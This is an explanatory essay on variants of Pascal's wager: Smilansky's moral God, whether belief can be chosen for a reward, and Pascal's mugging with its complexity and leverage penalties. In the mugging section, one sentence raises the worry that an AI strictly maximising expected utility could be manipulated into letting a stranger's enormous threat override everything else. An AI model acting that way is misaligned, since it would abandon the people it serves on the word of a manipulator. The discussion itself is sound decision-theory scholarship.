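An argument for the opposite bet can use a familiar kind of God instead of an invented one. Smilansky (2022), in *Reversing Pascal*, argues that if there is a God who knows everything and cares deeply about morality, people may be safer living secular lives.

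Smilansky begins with what he calls "The Puzzle". Anyone who firmly believed that such a God would severely punish theft, serious lies and adultery would be foolish to commit them. Yet many apparently religious people do so repeatedly. They might be extremely weak-willed or irrational, but Smilansky doubts that this explains most cases. Few drivers speed when they can see a police car, and people who have affairs take care to hide them from their spouses, so they are capable of self-control and foresight. He concludes that many of these people do not really believe in God, or believe only weakly.

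If so, their prayers, their religious teaching of their children and their condemnation of others are largely pretence. A secular person who steals or commits adultery may lie about it, but doesn't also pretend to be devout. Smilansky expects a moral God to judge the religious wrongdoer more harshly. Someone who fears they may do serious wrong therefore takes an extra risk by becoming religious.

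Smilansky accepts that his conclusion could change if religion greatly reduced serious wrongdoing, or if very few religious people did serious wrong. He finds the evidence mixed. Japan, the Czech Republic and the Scandinavian countries have little religion and little crime, but religious people report somewhat less infidelity. He also notes that the effect of belief is hard to separate from other influences such as social control.

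In *Religion, hypocrisy, and betting on secularity*, Lebens and Statman (2023) reply that the behaviour isn't so puzzling. Many religious people have faith, which can survive serious doubt, rather than firm belief. The punishment is also distant, so people can more easily deceive themselves about it. In a story from the Talmud, the dying Rabbi Yochanan ben Zakkai wishes that his students will fear God as much as they fear other people. They ask whether that is all, and he answers that it would be a great deal, since wrongdoers mainly hope that no person will see them.

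Lebens and Statman also argue that the wager works only if hypocrisy is a "master-vice" that outweighs almost everything else. Smilansky told them that he doesn't hold this view. If hypocrisy were a master-vice, the safest course would be to have the lowest possible standards, because an open egoist has nothing to be hypocritical about. A religious person who became secular only to escape God's anger would also be pretending in a new way.

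These objections weaken Smilansky's case, although he may not need hypocrisy to be a master-vice. His wager depends on whether religion reduces wrongdoing enough to offset the harsher judgement. Suppose a secular person has a 20% chance of serious wrongdoing, with a punishment of 100 units, and becoming religious lowers the chance to 16%. The expected punishment for the secular person is 20 units. For the religious person it is 19.2 units if hypocrisy raises the punishment to 120, but 24 units if it raises it to 150. A modest moral benefit could therefore defeat Smilansky's wager unless the additional punishment is large, and nobody knows how large it would be.

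Smilansky also assumes that God does not condemn people merely for unbelief. His moral God is therefore another possibility to weigh against Pascal's God or the hidden rewarder, and doesn't change your credence in either. Jordan can't dismiss this God for lacking a tradition, as he can Martin's Perverse Master, although Lebens and Statman point out that the established religions also care about worship.

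Someone who quietly believes in a hidden rewarder makes no show of devotion and follows no religious code, so Smilansky's moral God would have little reason to punish them for hypocrisy. The risk is greater for someone who only acts like a believer, which may be all a person persuaded by a wager can do.

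## Whether one can believe for the sake of a reward

You could accept that the hidden rewarder might exist and that it has no serious rivals, and still be unable to do what it rewards. Premise 4 is that a person can believe, or at least act as a believer, for the sake of a reward, and that doing so is permissible. Even if that is true, the agent might not reward someone who came to believe in this way.

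### Believing at will

In *The Will to Believe* (1896), the American philosopher William James says that you can't make yourself believe that Abraham Lincoln is a myth, that you are well when you are in bed with rheumatism, or that the two one-dollar bills in your pocket add up to a hundred dollars. Saying these things doesn't make you believe them.

Shah (2006), in *A New Argument for Evidentialism*, quotes the philosopher Richard Foley's example of being offered a million dollars to believe that the earth is flat. The offer may convince you that the belief would be good for your finances, but it won't convince you that the earth is flat. If the offer were instead for wearing a badge that said the earth is flat, you could wear it just for the money.

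Other beliefs may be easier to choose. Rinard suggests in *Equal Treatment for Belief* that people can perhaps simply decide to believe that a friend is innocent or that they will recover from a disease. She also thinks we might learn to believe at will, as we learn to ride a bike.

Believing in the hidden rewarder is harder than believing in your friend's innocence. Your evidence might leave you with a credence of 0.4 that your friend is innocent, which is already close to one half. If your credence in the hidden rewarder is one in a million, raising it to one half would ordinarily take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a million, and your friend's story may not be evidence at all.

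### Pascal's advice

Pascal's imagined critic has the same difficulty. He accepts the argument but says he is "so made" that he cannot believe. Pascal tells him to copy former unbelievers and act as if he believed, for example by taking holy water and having masses said. Pascal thinks the critic's passions are standing in his way, and that acting like this will weaken them and lead to belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that wagering in this sense is a way of living that continues until death, and that today you decide whether to start.

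There is some evidence that the method can work. Anderson and Collette report an example that Garber takes from T. M. Luhrmann, who studied educated professionals in England who practised magic. She went to their meetings, read their literature and joined in their rites. After a while she began to believe that she was seeing druids and feeling magical power flow through her body. This is only one person's experience, but she had gone to study the believers and did not intend to become one.

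Garber thinks this success is a problem for Pascal. Someone who gave up the old astronomy for Copernicus's could appreciate the reasons for the change beforehand. An unbeliever who starts going to mass can't yet see the reasons that will later seem convincing, and knows that other rituals might have made other religions seem just as convincing. To Garber, this looks too much like "intentional self-delusion".

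Someone trying to believe in the hidden rewarder has fewer ways to cultivate that belief. There are no masses to attend and no congregation to join. They could invent rituals, but they would know they had invented them. Rinard mentions selective attention to evidence as another way to influence one's beliefs, but here there is no favourable evidence to focus on.

The method doesn't have to be reliable to be worth trying under the expected utility rule. Suppose that believing would bring you a reward of 1,000 units, and that a year of practice would use up 20 units and have a one-in-ten chance of making you believe. The expected reward is then 100 units, five times what you give up. If the chance of success is only one in a hundred, the expected reward is 10 units and the practice isn't worth it.

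Jackson calls this kind of practice an acceptance wager, and most people can make one whenever they like. What she calls a doxastic wager requires actually believing. Acting may be the only way to come to believe, and even that may not work.

### Clifford and James

Even if you could bring yourself to believe, the English mathematician William Kingdon Clifford argues in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) that it would be wrong. He describes a shipowner who has doubts about an old ship that is about to carry emigrants overseas. An overhaul would be expensive, so the shipowner reminds himself that the ship has survived many storms and that Providence will protect the families on board. He becomes sincerely convinced that the ship is safe, but it sinks, and he collects the insurance money.

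Clifford holds the shipowner responsible for the deaths. His sincerity is no excuse, because he came to his belief by stifling his doubts. Clifford adds that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, since he would still have had no right to the belief. He concludes that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence."

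Clifford's shipowner sent people to sea in an unsound ship, but someone who believes in a hidden rewarder doesn't endanger anyone that way and could keep the belief private. Clifford argues that no belief is really private. Each time we believe something for a bad reason, we get worse at doubting and weighing evidence, and other people learn that they needn't be careful about what they tell us. This is a fair worry about the wager, because if a large enough promise can make you believe one story, anyone who thinks of a larger promise can make you believe another. But Clifford offers no evidence that one unsupported belief has this effect, and it seems possible to be credulous about one subject and careful about others.

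Clifford also says that we sometimes have a duty to act on a probability without believing, because acting may produce the evidence we lack. This reason does not support an acceptance wager on an agent that hides perfectly, since no action could produce evidence of it.

James thinks that Clifford's rule is too strict. There are two things we want from our beliefs, to have true ones and to avoid false ones, and a person who cares only about avoiding error can simply believe nothing. James compares Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound. He argues that our feelings may settle a question if the evidence can't and if the choice is what he calls a "genuine option". Such a choice must be:

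- Living: both possibilities have some appeal to you as things that might be true. James's American audience could take Christianity and agnosticism seriously, but not a claim by the Mahdi, the redeemer whom some Muslims expect.
- Forced: you can't avoid choosing. You can avoid choosing between going out with an umbrella and going out without one by staying at home, but you can't avoid either accepting a truth or going without it.
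- Momentous: the opportunity is unique and the stakes are high, as when a polar explorer invites you on an expedition to the North Pole.

The hidden rewarder offers a forced choice, because suspending judgement forfeits the reward. The choice is also momentous if the reward is a billion units. But for most people it is about as dead an option as believing in the Mahdi was for James's audience. James imagines the Mahdi writing to promise them infinite happiness if they confess their faith in him, and says the letter would have no effect on them, even though it uses Pascal's logic.

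James measures how live a hypothesis is by a person's willingness to act on it. Someone who strictly maximises expected utility is willing to act on the hypothesis of a hidden rewarder, so the wager could make a dead hypothesis live. Feezell objects that liveness in this sense depends on the person and has nothing to do with whether a claim is plausible. Some people, for example, find it natural to take a child with cancer to a faith healer. Feezell prefers Michael Martin's suggestion that an option should count as live only if the available evidence doesn't make it improbable, which would exclude anything with a credence of one in a million.

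Even without that change, the hidden rewarder fits James's argument badly. He restricts it to questions that the intellect can't decide, whereas someone who thinks a claim is almost certainly false has more or less decided. His most persuasive examples also involve beliefs that help make themselves true, but believing in a hidden rewarder can't bring one into existence. In one example, if you trust that a new acquaintance likes you, you will behave warmly and they probably will like you. In another, train passengers could overpower a few robbers if each believed the others would fight back too.

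James does have one argument that applies here. He says that a rule of thinking is irrational if it would prevent him from acknowledging certain truths even if they "were really there". Clifford's rule would prevent you from believing in a hidden rewarder even if there was one. But a more permissive rule would also let you believe falsehoods. If you believed a million unrelated claims that each had a one-in-a-million chance of being true, you would on average get one truth and 999,999 errors. That is a poor exchange unless something other than truth makes up for the errors, as the reward is supposed to.

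### The wrong kind of reason

Suppose a demon threatens to torture you unless you admire it. The threat gives you an excellent reason to want to admire the demon, and to take a pill that would make you do so. But it doesn't show that the demon is admirable, as kindness or courage would. Philosophers call the threat the "wrong kind of reason" for admiration.

This causes a problem for anyone who thinks that being admirable just means being something we have reason to admire. If the demon's threat counts as a reason to admire it, the demon is admirable because it threatens people. To avoid this, we need to distinguish the two kinds of reason or show that the threat is only a reason to make yourself admire the demon.

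The hidden rewarder's billion units look like the same kind of reason. They make believing in the agent desirable without making the agent any more likely to exist. Evidentialists conclude that the reward is no reason for belief. Pragmatists, in this debate, hold that at least some practical benefits are reasons for belief.

Shah defends evidentialism by considering how we make up our minds. If you ask yourself whether to believe that it is snowing, you look outside. The question of whether to believe something gives way to the question of whether it is true, a feature of deliberation that philosophers call transparency. His argument is roughly this:

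1. Something is a reason for you to believe a claim only if you could believe the claim for that reason.
2. You could do so only if the reason could move you towards belief while you were deliberating about whether to believe.
3. Only considerations that bear on whether the claim is true can do this.
4. Therefore, only evidence can be a reason for belief.

Shah supports the first two steps with the idea that reasons are supposed to guide people. It might be wonderful if you jumped over the moon, but it makes no sense to tell you that you have a reason to. He accepts that wishful thinking can influence belief, but denies that it can do so as a step in deliberation. In his view, transparency comes from the concept of belief itself, because a belief is correct only if it is true.

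Foley accepts that we deliberate in this way but doesn't accept that this shows what our reasons are. He treats it as a psychological obstacle that can stop people from believing what they have good practical reasons to believe. Similarly, someone with a phobia of flying may have a good reason to board a plane even if they can't bring themselves to do it. Shah could answer that the obstacle to believing for money is permanent, unlike a phobia, which can be cured.

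Thomas Kelly similarly argues that practical reasons can't be the basis of a belief. Gava, in the *Theoretical philosophy* lecture slides, raises the possible criticism that Kelly confuses a description of how people believe with a claim about how they should. Gava thinks Shah's version can answer it.

Susanna Rinard takes the other side. She defends "Equal Treatment", the view that the same principles determine what you should believe and what you should do. In *No Exception for Belief* (2017), she argues that if wearing a raincoat is rational exactly when it maximises expected value, then believing something is rational exactly when believing it maximises expected value. She accepts that evidence usually gives us a reason to believe, but only because true beliefs are usually useful.

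Rinard argues in *Against the New Evidentialists* (2015) that arguments like Shah's set too demanding a test for what counts as a reason, since the same test would rule out practical reasons for action, which evidentialists accept. Singh replies in *Evidentialism Doesn't Make an Exception for Belief* that evidentialists don't treat belief as a special case. This could be true if, as the demon example suggests, belief is one of many attitudes with their own standards. Fear, for instance, is appropriate in response to danger but not to a bribe.

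The dispute is still open. *An Epistemic-Practical Dilemma for Evidentialism* (2024) distinguishes Rinard's robust pragmatism from the moderate pragmatism of Foley and others, which accepts both practical and evidential reasons. Gordon-Smith argues that evidentialists and pragmatists are both wrong to assume that only evidence can properly enter into deliberation about whether something is true, because practical and moral considerations can too.

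A related idea is pragmatic encroachment, the view that the stakes can affect what you are justified in believing. Clifford's shipowner, for example, might need more evidence that his ship is sound because people will die if he is wrong. According to an article on Pascal's wager in The Philosophers' Magazine, work on this idea undermines the assumption that some beliefs are completely insulated from practical concerns. The stakes may change how much evidence you need, but to justify belief in the hidden rewarder they would have to reduce that amount to nothing.

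The same article reports Elliott Sober's complaint that Pascal isn't prudential enough. Pascal uses the reward to decide whether to believe in God, but he doesn't use it to choose his theology, in which only believers go to heaven. If you may choose your beliefs for their benefits, you could also choose the comfortable belief that the hidden agent rewards everyone. You would then see no need to give anything up for it.

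Part of the wager can still hold if evidentialism is true. Some evidentialists distinguish what you should believe from what you should get yourself to believe. They could say that the billion units are no reason to believe in the hidden rewarder but are a reason to take a pill that would make you believe in it. Premise 4 would then be false about belief but true about taking the pill. Equal Treatment applies only to options you have some control over, so it doesn't imply that you should believe in the agent if you have no way of doing so.

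### Bribes paid in accuracy

Someone who cares only about the truth may still be open to bribes. Epistemic decision theory treats choosing credences like choosing an act, except that the only goal is accuracy. In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), the philosopher Hilary Greaves describes cases where believing something plainly false seems to be the best way to achieve this goal.

In one example, Emily can see a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and they are more likely to come out the less she believes the first child is there. If her credence that the child is there is 0, all ten will certainly come out. If it is 1, each of them has a 50% chance of coming out.

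We can measure a credence's error by squaring its distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Emily knows how the children behave, so she can set her other ten credences to match their chances.

| Credence in the child she sees | Error about that child | Credence that each of the others will come out | Expected error about the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
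| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Emily minimizes her expected error by being certain that no child is in front of her. Most people would call that certainty irrational, since she can see the child. Greaves found no epistemic decision theory that seemed to match our judgements about cases like this.

A hidden rewarder could offer the same sort of bribe. Suppose it would give believers the true answers to a billion questions. If your credence that it exists is one in a million, you would expect to gain 1,000 true beliefs in return for one that is almost certainly false. Leaving happiness out of the calculation therefore does not stop the wager. An evidentialist has to say that your credence in a claim should depend on the evidence for that claim, even if another credence would make your beliefs more accurate overall.

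### Would the agent pay?

James suspected that Pascal's God would not reward people who believed because of a calculation. He said such faith would lack "the inner soul of faith's reality", and that if we were in God's place we would probably enjoy "cutting off believers of this pattern from their infinite reward." Feezell quotes two harsher versions of the objection. Michael Scriven says that "God is no fool" and will punish the calculating believer as a hypocrite. Mackie says that Pascal needs a God like a monarch "stupid enough and vain enough to be pleased with self-interested flattery."

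Terence Penelhum replies that Pascal never thought of self-interest as real faith. The calculation only gets people started, and they may end up with "the real thing", just as someone might take up running to lose weight and come to love it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another possible reply, that a sincere effort to believe already shows a purity of heart that God would reward.

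These replies depend on God's character, and we know very little about the hidden rewarder's. We do know that it rewards only belief without evidence, but this condition could mean several things.

Believing without evidence might mean only that you have no evidence that the agent exists. Someone who did the basic calculation and then took a pill that made them believe would meet this condition. The calculation comes to 999 units whether or not the agent exists, so it gives them a reason to want the belief but no evidence for it.

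The agent might instead require that you don't base your belief on anything you take to be evidence. The pill would still work, as long as you didn't later persuade yourself that you had seen signs. Pascal's method might fail, if Garber is right that it works by bringing people to see evidence. Luhrmann, for example, believed in druids because she seemed to see them. If your rituals led you to see signs of the agent, you would believe because of the signs and lose the reward. And if Shah is right about deliberation, nobody can reason their way to a belief without treating something as evidence, so only people who came to believe in some other way could qualify.

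It would also be hard to keep such a belief. If you remember that you believe in the agent only because you took a pill, you have good reason to doubt the belief. You could avoid this by forgetting about the pill, but then you would probably look for another explanation for your belief, and might settle on one that you took for evidence.

Finally, the agent might want belief that has no ulterior motive. The calculating believer then fails, unless the motive fades as Penelhum suggests.

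Someone who only acts like a believer doesn't qualify for the reward under any of the three interpretations. They might still gain if the agent rewards effort, as the encyclopedia suggests God might, but that would be a different agent from the one in the story and would need a separate credence.

These doubts reduce the value of trying to believe. In the earlier example, you lost 20 units by practicing for a year and had a one-in-ten chance of coming to believe, for an expected reward of 100 units. That figure assumed the agent would certainly reward you if you believed. If there is less than a one-in-five chance that it would reward someone who came to believe in this way, the expected reward is less than the 20 units you lose.

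## Pascal's mugging and the probability of enormous claims

Pascal's mugging is a finite version of the wager in which a stranger makes an enormous threat or promise and asks for a small payment. The stranger makes the claim in person, whereas the hidden rewarder never tells anyone about its reward, so you can ask how likely the stranger is to be telling the truth and whether your credence should fall as fast as the size of the threat or promise grows.

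### Huge numbers with short descriptions

Yudkowsky named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger asks him for five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. (In the film *The Matrix*, the world that people know is a computer simulation.)

The four arrows in the stranger's number are a notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers of 3 more than seven trillion levels high, and it has far more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

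You might expect such a strange story to have an extremely low prior. One way to assign priors is to write each hypothesis as a computer program and halve its prior for every bit, or binary digit, in the program. This is the idea behind Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of learning from evidence. A 20-bit hypothesis has a prior of about one in a million. Yudkowsky points out in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) that evidence can easily overcome a penalty of that size. If you toss a coin 20 times and write down the results, you become confident of a sequence to which you would have given a one-in-a-million chance beforehand.

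But the penalty depends only on the length of the program, and a short program can describe a huge number. Suppose the stranger's story takes 1,000 bits to describe if he threatens a googol (10¹⁰⁰) people. Changing that number to a googolplex (10 to the power of a googol) might take only ten more bits.

| People threatened | Length of the story | Prior | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 1,000 bits | about 10⁻³⁰¹ | about 10⁻²⁰¹ |
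| 10^(10¹⁰⁰) | 1,010 bits | about 10⁻³⁰⁴ | about 10^(10¹⁰⁰ − 304) |

The second threat is about a thousand times less probable than the first, but this makes almost no difference to a number as large as a googolplex. For the prior to be small enough to offset a googolplex, the story would have to be more than a googol bits long.

Yudkowsky would not pay, but in 2007 he could not satisfactorily explain why he shouldn't. He considered an extra penalty for hypotheses that need a lot of computing power. This would justify refusing the stranger, but it would also favour the theory that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since simulating a backdrop takes much less computing power. He was particularly worried about artificial intelligence, because a person would laugh at the threat, but a machine that strictly followed the calculation might let the threat override everything else.

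### Bostrom's mugger

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaces the threat with a promised reward. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, and promises to bring back twice as much the next day. Pascal refuses, and refuses again when the mugger offers ten times as much. He thinks the chance that the mugger would keep his word is perhaps one in a thousand, so the mugger offers 2,000 times as much. Pascal replies that he is much less likely to see 20,000 livres than 100, since he doubts the mugger has that much money.

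The mugger then claims to be an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension" who can provide any finite amount of happiness. Before naming a reward, he asks how likely it is that he has these powers and would use them to keep any promise he made. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, or 10¹⁸:

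10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 expected days

This Pascal values every happy day equally, however many he has, so paying leaves him 99 days better off on average. When Pascal mentions his doubts about infinite values, the mugger assures him that his own powers are "strictly finite", and Pascal hands over the wallet.

Pascal was wrong to settle on a credence before he knew the size of the reward. His reply about the 20,000 livres was better because it let his credence fall as the offer rose. Kaczmarek's version of the story, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, leaves out the early choice of a credence, and a shifty man simply offers to save a quadrillion people by magic.

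Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue with a more careful Pascal. He won't name a single credence, but he offers a formula for the probability that the mugger would deliver *x* days of bliss:

1 / (10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000))

For 10¹⁸ days, the probability is about 10⁻²⁴, so the expected reward is a millionth of a day. A larger promise doesn't increase the expected reward, because the probability falls about as fast as the number of days rises. This formula can protect Pascal from a single promise, but he still needs a reason to choose it over one in which the probability falls more slowly.

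A complexity prior would also protect Pascal from Bostrom's original offer. Yudkowsky argues that the 10¹⁸ days offered are far too few to outweigh such a prior. That number is about 2⁶⁰, so if describing an Operator of the Seventh Dimension takes much more than 60 bits, the expected reward is less than a day.

The hidden rewarder's promised billion units is only about 2³⁰. A credence of one in a million corresponds to a description of about 20 bits, less than three typed letters usually take up on a computer. The exact length depends on the programming language, but 20 bits is very little for describing a powerful agent that rewards belief. By this standard, the credence in the basic calculation is much too high. A defender could respond by raising the reward to a googolplex, which would add very little to the description.

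### Is the mugger's word evidence?

Your friend has no access to the hidden rewarder, but Bostrom's mugger is talking about himself and would know whether he had magical powers. He admits that his word isn't conclusive but says it surely counts "a little bit" in favour of his claim.

One reader of *Pascal's Mugging* argued that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Another replied that what we know about people may not apply to the stranger if he really has powers from outside our world, and that if he doesn't, he has started the conversation with an outrageous lie for profit.

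Hiller and Hasan argue that the mugger's offer is evidence against his having the powers he claims. A being that could create quadrillions of happy days would have little need of 10 livres, but an ordinary swindler would want them. Suppose a swindler would make such an offer one time in a thousand, and a being with the powers one time in a million. The likelihood ratio is then one in a thousand, so a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ that the mugger has the powers falls to 10⁻¹⁹. The expected value of his promise of 10¹⁸ days is then only a tenth of a day, so Pascal should refuse.

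This is a good reason to trust the mugger less after he speaks, but it lowers the credence only once. If he multiplied his offer by another thousand, the expected reward would return to 100 days unless the larger promise made him even less credible. The reasoning also wouldn't apply to someone with a plausible reason to want the money.

### Sums that never settle

Even without a mugger, you might have to consider every enormous outcome your actions could conceivably cause. Suppose there are infinitely many hypotheses about what will happen if you buy a sandwich. Their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the values of buying the sandwich under them are 4, −16, 64, −256 and so on. Multiplying each value by its probability gives 2, −4, 8, −16 and so on, so the running total is 2, −2, 6, −10, with ever wider swings. Because the total never settles on a number, the expected utility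 of buying the sandwich is undefined.

You could avoid this by giving the later hypotheses much lower probabilities, but de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that this fails for a class of priors. These priors give a positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits the evidence, and a program could compute a positive lower bound for each probability. De Blanc also assumes that the utility function is computable and unbounded, meaning there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be.

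The proof works roughly as follows:

1. List all possible computer programs in order. For an action the agent hasn't tried, find the largest number that any of the first *n* programs predicts as the result. Call this record *B*(*n*).
2. No program can calculate numbers that stay ahead of *B*(*n*). If one could, you could use it to write a program whose own prediction was larger than the record at its place in the list, which is impossible.
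3. For each record, there is a hypothesis that fits all the agent's evidence but predicts an outcome whose utility is at least as large as the record, whether good or bad. There is always such an outcome because utility is unbounded.
4. A program can calculate how fast the minimum probabilities of these hypotheses shrink. By step 2, the records therefore outgrow them again and again.
5. For infinitely many hypotheses, probability times utility is at least 1 in size. A sum with infinitely many terms of that size can't settle on a total.

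With a prior of this kind, a computable utility function must be bounded to give every action an expected utility. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to agents whose utility depends on everything they perceive. He concludes that such an agent with unbounded utility has "no way to choose between policies using expected utility". It might avoid this problem by considering fewer hypotheses or by having an uncomputable utility function. He suggests that the simplest solution may be to bound utility.

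This is a serious problem for the hidden-rewarder argument. The basic sum gives believing an expected utility of 999 only if nothing else of great value depends on what you believe. Regularity, the usual defence of premise 1, requires a positive credence in countless other possibilities too. If your utility is unbounded and your prior is of de Blanc's kind, believing and withholding belief both have undefined expected utilities, so premise 5 doesn't favour either. A real person may never face this exact problem, because nobody has a credence in every computable hypothesis. But a defender of the argument then has to explain why that person should consider the hidden rewarder while leaving out most other possibilities.

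### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a different reason to doubt the mugger, which is that one person rarely controls the fate of a great many others. At most about one person in a million can have sole control over the fate of a million people, so a randomly chosen person has about a one-in-a-million chance of being in that position. Your prior for having sole control over the fate of *N* people should therefore be roughly 1/*N*. Yudkowsky calls this a "leverage penalty".

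Under this rule, the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. If he offers to save *N* lives for five dollars, your prior is 1/*N* and you expect to save one life, whatever *N* is. But five dollars is still a very low price for saving a life. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky imagines someone bargaining the mugger down to a penny for a five-hundredth as many lives and leaving satisfied. He therefore combines the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty. If the story takes 1,000 bits to describe, you expect to save only about 10⁻³⁰¹ lives.

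The combination should also stop the total from growing without limit. With only the leverage penalty, a chance of 1/*N* to save *N* lives adds one expected life to the total, a chance of 1/(*N* + 1) to save *N* + 1 lives adds another, and so on forever. The complexity penalty makes these contributions shrink. This avoids de Blanc's result because the probabilities no longer have a minimum that depends only on the length of the hypothesis. A program can't generally work out in advance how many people a hypothesis involves.

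Hanson's reasoning fits Yudkowsky's stranger better than it fits Bostrom's mugger, who offers all the happy days to Pascal himself. The hidden rewarder also rewards each believer separately, so believing gives nobody power over anyone else. Yudkowsky mentions a broader version that applies to events instead of people, since few events can determine what happens in a huge number of others. You could apply this to the days of one life. If a decision today settles whether you will have a billion more happy days, then today has a role that only about one day in a billion can have. A prior of one in a billion would make the expected reward about equal to what the believer gives up, even before any penalty for complexity. This version is less clearly right, however, because the early decisions in a very long life may have unusually large effects.

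#### Refusing to believe the sky

Yudkowsky's main objection to the leverage penalty is that it might prevent you from ever believing that you could help an enormous number of people. In his story, a mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and you refuse because the prior is one in a googolplex. He then opens a fiery gap in the sky, and people on the next street scream. You still refuse, because overcoming that prior would take roughly a googol bits of evidence, far more than your senses can deliver in a lifetime. A hallucination caused by your neurons rearranging themselves by chance would always be a more likely explanation.

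Suppose a colleague at your physics institute shows you some simple equations that exactly explain dark energy. They fit petabytes of telescope data, but they also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people. That would give everyone now on Earth enormous influence, so if you reject any claim that implies such influence, you have to tell her that the equations are wrong. This seems absurd, since the size of the future shouldn't make good evidence about dark energy worthless.

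The leverage penalty causes no such trouble with numbers small enough to fit in the observable universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable galaxies could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that their future depends on the roughly 10¹¹ people who have ever lived on Earth. He puts the prior probability of being in such an influential group at about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and he estimates that your eyes send you a million bits a second. Looking around the room can therefore convince you that you are a human on Earth, if you take what you see at face value.

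Yudkowsky also found a partial answer for the larger numbers. Suppose the gap in the sky is a billion times more probable if the mugger is telling the truth. Your credence then rises from 1/*N* to 10⁹/*N*, and paying saves a billion lives in expectation, so you give him the five dollars even though you still think he is almost certainly lying. How seriously you take him depends on the strength of his evidence, not the number he names. Yudkowsky finds this reasoning suspiciously clever, but less foolish than ignoring the gap in the sky.

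He would react differently himself. If he saw strong evidence for something he had thought practically impossible, he would conclude that his prior had been badly wrong and start listening to the mugger. He tentatively supports the combined penalty because he can't think of a better prior, but he describes the problem as still wide open.

*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also defends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken. It accepts that such a prior would still allow some long-odds gambles. The concession is reasonable because the aim was to avoid being at the mercy of anyone who can name a large number, and a person can do that while still taking long-odds gambles that are supported by evidence.

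### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan don't think a better prior solves the problem. In their dialogue, Pascal's formula works until the mugger introduces his Boss. If the mugger was going to promise *x* days of bliss, the Boss will have 2ˣ others silently promise the same. Pascal's expected utility then no longer converges, and dividing it by 1,000 quadrillion because the story is so outlandish doesn't help. He could switch to a formula that makes the probabilities fall exponentially, but his only reason would be to avoid paying. He could refuse to assign probabilities to the promises at all, but then he would have to explain why he assigns them to other things.

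A stranger asks Pascal what might happen if he keeps his wallet. Somebody else in the alley might reward him with 1,000 quadrillion happy days for refusing. This seems fantastic, but so does the mugger's offer. Hiller and Hasan argue that the offer seemed attractive only because it made one remote possibility salient, so Pascal included it in his calculation but left out countless similar ones that nobody had mentioned. If each remote reward for paying is matched by an equally large and equally probable reward for refusing, Pascal can leave out both sets and keep his money.

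Hiller and Hasan call this the "many muggers" response, after the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. It keeps the expected utility rule and doesn't treat small probabilities as zero. Pascal ignores the mugger's reward because something else balances it, but he should still consider small chances that aren't balanced. Driving a car, for instance, has a slight chance of making the climate worse and a slight chance of making it better, but harm is more likely, so the two don't cancel.

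The response also gives a sensible answer in another case from Kaczmarek. A warlord is withholding medicine that could save millions of children. She will release it in return for your pocket change if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. The chance is tiny, but snow does sometimes fall in warm places, and you have no reason to think she would be just as likely to release the medicine if you refused. Since no equally likely opposite outcome cancels the chance, it stays in the calculation, and most people would probably agree that you should pay.

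### Does speaking break the symmetry?

The many-muggers response works only if a reward for paying and a reward for refusing are almost exactly equally likely. As with the hidden rewarder and the opposite rewarder, paying is favoured if the reward for paying is more likely by a gap larger than the cost divided by the reward. With 10¹⁸ days at stake, a wallet worth one day and a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of a reward for paying, a gap of more than 1% of that chance favours paying. If the mugger offers 10³⁰ days at the same chance, a gap of more than one part in a hundred trillion is enough.

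An offer that you merely imagine gives you no reason to expect a difference in probability between saving people and killing them. You can just as easily imagine the opposite offer, and imagining something isn't evidence for it. But Yudkowsky argues in *Pascal's Muggle* that even if the two outcomes started out equally probable, a stranger's saying that he would "save" people would favour one of them at least slightly. With a large enough number of lives at stake, any slight difference would determine the choice.

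In Hiller and Hasan's version, Pascal doubts that the mugger's offer makes a reward for paying any more likely than a reward for refusing. We can test this by considering the mugger separately from everyone else who might have magical powers. Either the mugger or someone else could have the powers, and that person could reward either paying or refusing. Suppose that before anyone speaks, each of these four possibilities has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ and would bring the same reward. The offer makes it a thousand times less likely that the mugger has the powers and would reward paying. It counts twice as heavily against his having the powers and rewarding refusal, since someone who wanted to reward refusal would be less likely to ask for money.

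| Possibility | Before the offer | After the offer |
|---|---|---|
| The mugger rewards people who pay | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁹ |
| The mugger rewards people who refuse | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Someone else rewards people who pay | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Someone else rewards people who refuse | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ |

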